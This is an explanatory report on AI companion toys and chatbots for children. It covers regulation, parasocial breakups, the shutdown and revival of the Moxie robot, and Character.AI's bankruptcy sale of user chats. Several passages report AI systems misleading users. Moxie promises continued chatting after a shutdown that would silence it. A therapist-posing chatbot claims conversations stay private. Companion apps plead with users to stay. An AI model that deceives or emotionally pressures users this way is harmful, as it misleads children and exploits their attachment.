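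Britain's children's code, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces under data protection law, applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, including connected toys. Under the code, companies should not use children's personal data to keep them engaged. It also suggests pause buttons that let a child take a break without losing progress. Saha and colleagues argue that limits on nudging children to stay engaged may need to cover a character's language, personality and simulated emotions. This is difficult under the code because it is based on data law. A toy uses a child's data if it stores the fact that her hamster died and mentions it to keep her talking, but it may not if it makes the same plea to every child to stay.

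The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors, according to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*. The same article notes that the European Union's AI Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour. That ban could cover a toy that advises a child to jump off a roof, but it wouldn't obviously cover one that says it will be lonely.

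*Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from January 1, 2027, but it is a blog post and therefore a weak source for what a law requires. Campaigners want other states to go further, and *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes their calls for bans in December 2026. A year earlier, PIRG took a narrower position, recommending that companies neither design nor market AI toys as "emotional companions for children" (quoted in The National, 2025).

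A ban doesn't require knowing which feature does the harm, an advantage while the evidence is so thin. But if lawmakers defined the products broadly, a ban would also remove characters with a narrow teaching role, which have the best record of helping young children learn. PIRG's recommendation would allow them.

In November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent testing shows they are safe, Daily Voice reports. Testing can change products. FoloToy suspended sales of its Kumma bear after PIRG's 2025 tests, and a year later the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats. But dependence takes longer to test for than inappropriate content. An adult can check in an afternoon whether a toy talks about knives, while researchers would have to follow a 5-year-old for three months to find out whether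 she can still put the toy away after that time.

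## When a character changes or disappears

A parasocial breakup is the end of a bond with a character, and the distress that may follow. Breakups with television characters usually happen because the child changes. In Bond and Calvert's survey, parents of children aged 2 to 8 most often explained breakups by saying that the child had matured, been drawn to other characters or grown too used to the old one. Aguiar, Richards and colleagues (2019) surveyed 138 parents of preschool and school-aged children for *Children's Parasocial Breakups With Media Characters From the Perspective of the Parent*. The parents reported that 51% of the children had gone through a breakup and that the bonds had lasted about two years.

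A child who moves on in this way loses very little. A 7-year-old who has outgrown Elmo can still watch him when she is ill in bed.

Viewers can also lose a character they still like, because a writer kills it off or a broadcaster cancels the programme. Möri (2024), in *Farewell on screen*, distinguishes these forced endings from a viewer's own decision to stop. Cohen (2003), in *Parasocial Breakups*, asked Israeli viewers to imagine that their favourite television personality had gone off the air. To show how upset they expected to be, they rated 13 statements from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (very true). The average rating was 1.74 among adults and 2.14 among the 82 high-school students. The students expected to be more upset, but their bonds were not significantly stronger than the adults', so the strength of the bond doesn't seem to explain the difference.

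Both averages are low. Adults rated "feel like I lost a close friend" only 1.33. Their highest ratings went to watching the same person in another programme (2.65) and finding somebody new to like (2.44), which sound more like ways of coping than signs of distress. Most of the adults had also chosen a presenter of news, current affairs or talk shows, and viewers expected to mind more about losing a fictional character.

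Cohen's next paper, *Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* (2004), also reports on 381 Israeli adults, apparently the same ones. Those with stronger bonds expected more distress. People with an anxious-ambivalent attachment style, who typically want closeness but worry that others will leave them, expected the most. The adults were predicting their feelings about a loss that hadn't happened, so the results are weak evidence of how a 5-year-old reacts when a toy stops talking.

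### What goes when the service stops

A child can still watch recordings of a cancelled cartoon, but an AI toy that depends on its maker's servers stops answering when the company turns them off, even if the child still wants to talk to it. The company can also rewrite the character's personality or raise the price of talking to it. The child may also lose what she helped create. If she and the toy invented a secret language, the only written record of it may be in the company's database.

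### The end of Moxie

Embodied sold Moxie, a small $799 robot with an animated face that used a language model to talk with children aged 5 to 10. Khan (2022), in *An eerily human-like robot called Moxie is helping kids’ mental health*, reports that the company's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, considered it a success if children made friends and stopped talking to Moxie. Such an ending would have been much like the breakups parents described to Bond and Calvert.

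In December 2024, after an investor withdrew, Embodied announced that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that children had already bonded with the company's robot, Moxie, and that its ability to learn about its owner would add to their sense of loss. Embodied warned families in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working within days. The company offered no refunds and had no staff left to answer questions. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without warning, and it described the announcement as a courtesy.

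Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. According to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*, the letter came from the "G.R.L. (Global Robotics Lab)". In Moxie's backstory, described in Embodied's *Moxie Presents Social-Emotional Learning (SEL) for Life*, this laboratory sent Moxie on a mission to learn how to be a good friend to humans. A letter from inside the story may have been gentler for a 5-year-old than an account of a failed funding round. A 10-year-old might have asked why the laboratory couldn't keep Moxie going, and her parents would have had to tell her about the company anyway.

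Parents and other owners posted videos of their goodbyes, some with children in tears. One post quoted by AppleInsider, about a father breaking the news to his daughter, compared the loss to "a death of a family member". The videos don't show how common such distress was, because families whose children weren't upset had little reason to film them. Nobody seems to have studied how the children fared afterwards.

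The robot's own words could be misleading. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which an owner named Heather asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said it liked the idea, adding "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together", but the robot couldn't chat without the servers. A language model can easily produce a comforting line like this if nobody has given it instructions for a shutdown, and a 6-year-old who heard it might wait for the robot to start talking again.

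The warning of a few days also turned out to be wrong. Embodied had told families that it could not replicate Moxie's cloud services locally, but within two months it released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot from a home computer. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, the company told owners to update their robots before its servers closed, by January 30, 2025 at the latest. It provided no technical support and referred them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video for help. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*, which argues for end-of-life standards for robots, points out that OpenMoxie works only on robots with that update. A parent who had put Moxie away in December to spare a child's feelings could easily have missed the update.

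Moxie then came back under a new owner, Moxie Robots, which Kush Taneja founded in 2025, according to the company's *About Us*. The company bought the rights to the robot but did not receive the old conversations, and it warns returning families that "Moxie will NOT remember your child". The service costs $39 a month, and owners can move up the waiting list by sharing the news with friends and family.

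Restarting Moxie without the old data protects the child's privacy, but the robot still has the same face and name as the one she knew. Children aged 7 to 9 at the summer school tried to correct toys that forgot things. A child might try the same with Moxie, but it would have no old data to retrieve. No one knows whether she would find this funny or feel that she had lost her friend a second time.

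### Character.AI shuts out minors, then goes bankrupt

In November 2025, Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18. The characters remained available to adults, so a 16-year-old could lose access to a character she had written while strangers could still use it.

There is little research on how teenagers reacted to the new rule. The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected from 13- to 17-year-olds stop in April 2025, seven months before the rule. Those teenagers gave frustration with earlier restrictions as one reason for leaving, so the new rule may have helped some of them stop. Others may have gone to a service with fewer protections. Nobody seems to have measured how many did either.

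Character.AI, which had settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers earlier in the year, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. Under Chapter 11, a US court supervises a company while it reorganises or sells its assets, which in this case included a great many private conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, put the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, of which 2.1 million belonged to registered minors.

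The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required the backer to be named. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the proposed terms did not limit what the buyer could do with the chats.

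Users had some reason to expect their conversations to stay private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and told consumer groups' testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A chatbot can't guarantee that, because the company holds the record of the conversation and a bankruptcy court can approve the record's sale. Jones wanted the sale paused until the court had established how the company built its models and whether it had the right to sell them.

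Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated December 2, Character.AI says that existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. The court, which still has to approve the sale, has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. Character.AI expects to complete the deal around the end of the month.

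Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale answers much of the attorneys general's objection, but perhaps not all of it. They also asked for protection of chats that users "created when they were minors". A 19-year-old who confided in a chatbot at 15 now has an adult account, and those conversations would apparently go to the buyer with it. The chats of a 14-year-old who gave a false age when signing up might also go to the buyer.

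Teenagers whose accounts stay behind may lose their history under the same rule that protects their secrets. The announcement doesn't specify whether they can save a copy first. Some will be glad to lose the record, but others may have spent years building a character in it.

### What is known about grief

The best evidence that people grieve for a chatbot comes from adults. De Freitas describes research on what Replika users wrote on Reddit before and after the company removed erotic role-play, and compares it with the reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but the Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion's personality had gone. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

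The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion. The users expected to mourn it more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. A beloved pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more. They didn't expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion, which suggests that mourning it differs from being annoyed at a product that has stopped working.

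Replika is officially for adults only, and the change that upset its users removed a sexual feature, so neither result applies directly to a child with a talking toy. The Reddit posts in Namvarpour and colleagues' larger study show that some teenagers grieved even though they knew the character was artificial. For children under 11, the evidence is mostly the Moxie videos and what parents wrote beside them.

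### Farewells that somebody plans

Researchers who study children and robots over several weeks nearly always have to take the robot away at the end. They could use these endings to find out how a character should say goodbye, but no published experiment seems to compare a planned farewell with an ordinary last session.

The closest evidence is the Dutch study in which children aged 9 to 12 still rated their relationship with a robot highly when they met it again after nine months. The bond can evidently survive a long absence, but the ratings don't measure how the children felt when the robot left.

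An experiment would be fairly easy to run. In the last session, the robot could tell half the children that it was leaving and wouldn't be able to talk to them any more, then look back with them at something they had made together. The other half would have a normal session, and an adult would tell them afterwards that the robot was leaving. A week later, parents could report whether the child had asked for the robot or seemed upset. Both groups would lose the robot anyway, so the study wouldn't cause any extra loss.

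### Which remedies would help

According to work cited by Namvarpour and colleagues, companies should prepare for the end of a companion service by giving users notice, help during the transition and histories they can take with them. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and iFixit, have asked for more. In a 2024 letter described by Popular Science, they called on the US Federal Trade Commission to look into products that depend on a company's software. They wanted companies to guarantee a minimum period of support and keep products' core functions working without the internet.

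The simplest remedy is to give families notice of a shutdown, but the date has to be accurate. Embodied's warning of a shutdown "within days" probably led some families to say goodbye weeks before the servers closed. Parents need the date well in advance so they can choose when to tell their child, who may need only a few days' notice.

**A staged ending** would give the child a last story or a last visit. The designer should write the important lines in advance, since Moxie's remark about the shelf shows what a language model may improvise. The farewell should be brief. If a robot asked a child for her favourite memory, told her it loved her and then mentioned that the company needs money, its plea would be much like those of companion apps that beg users to stay. Embodied's founder said some parents had offered to pay subscriptions far higher than any the company had considered, so attached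 families may be easy to press for money.

**A copy of the history** can be a transcript that the child reads or listens to, or a file of memories that another company's software could load to continue the character. Moxie's new owner lets families export and delete their data. Teenagers may want to do both, because people who leave these services can struggle to keep the conversations they value and to delete the ones they regret.

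**Support from adults** costs a company almost nothing, and a parent can see how the child is taking the news. This support depends on the parent knowing about the bond, which is likely with a robot in the living room but less likely with a chatbot on a 15-year-old's phone. A service for teenagers would therefore also need to direct them to someone they could talk to.

**A duty to keep the service running** would do the most to prevent sudden losses, but a bankrupt company can't pay for servers. Lawmakers could require companies to set money aside for each toy they sell, or to release software like OpenMoxie. Releasing software passes the risk to families. Embodied didn't guarantee that OpenMoxie was secure or complied with any regulations, and nobody had to repair a filter that stopped working.

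The main objection to several of these remedies is that they prolong a bond that may be doing harm. A 15-year-old who is losing sleep over a chatbot could talk to it every night during a month's notice, then load the history into another service and continue. For that teenager, an abrupt end might be better. De Freitas, however, generally wants designers to avoid abrupt updates because they make an attachment less secure. Neither position has been tested with minors.

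The objection applies mainly to remedies that keep the character talking, such as a duty to keep the service running or a file that another chatbot can load. It applies much less to a few days' warning, a conversation with a parent, or a transcript that is only for reading. For example, the parents of a 6-year-old could print the stories she made up with her robot and read them to her at bedtime.
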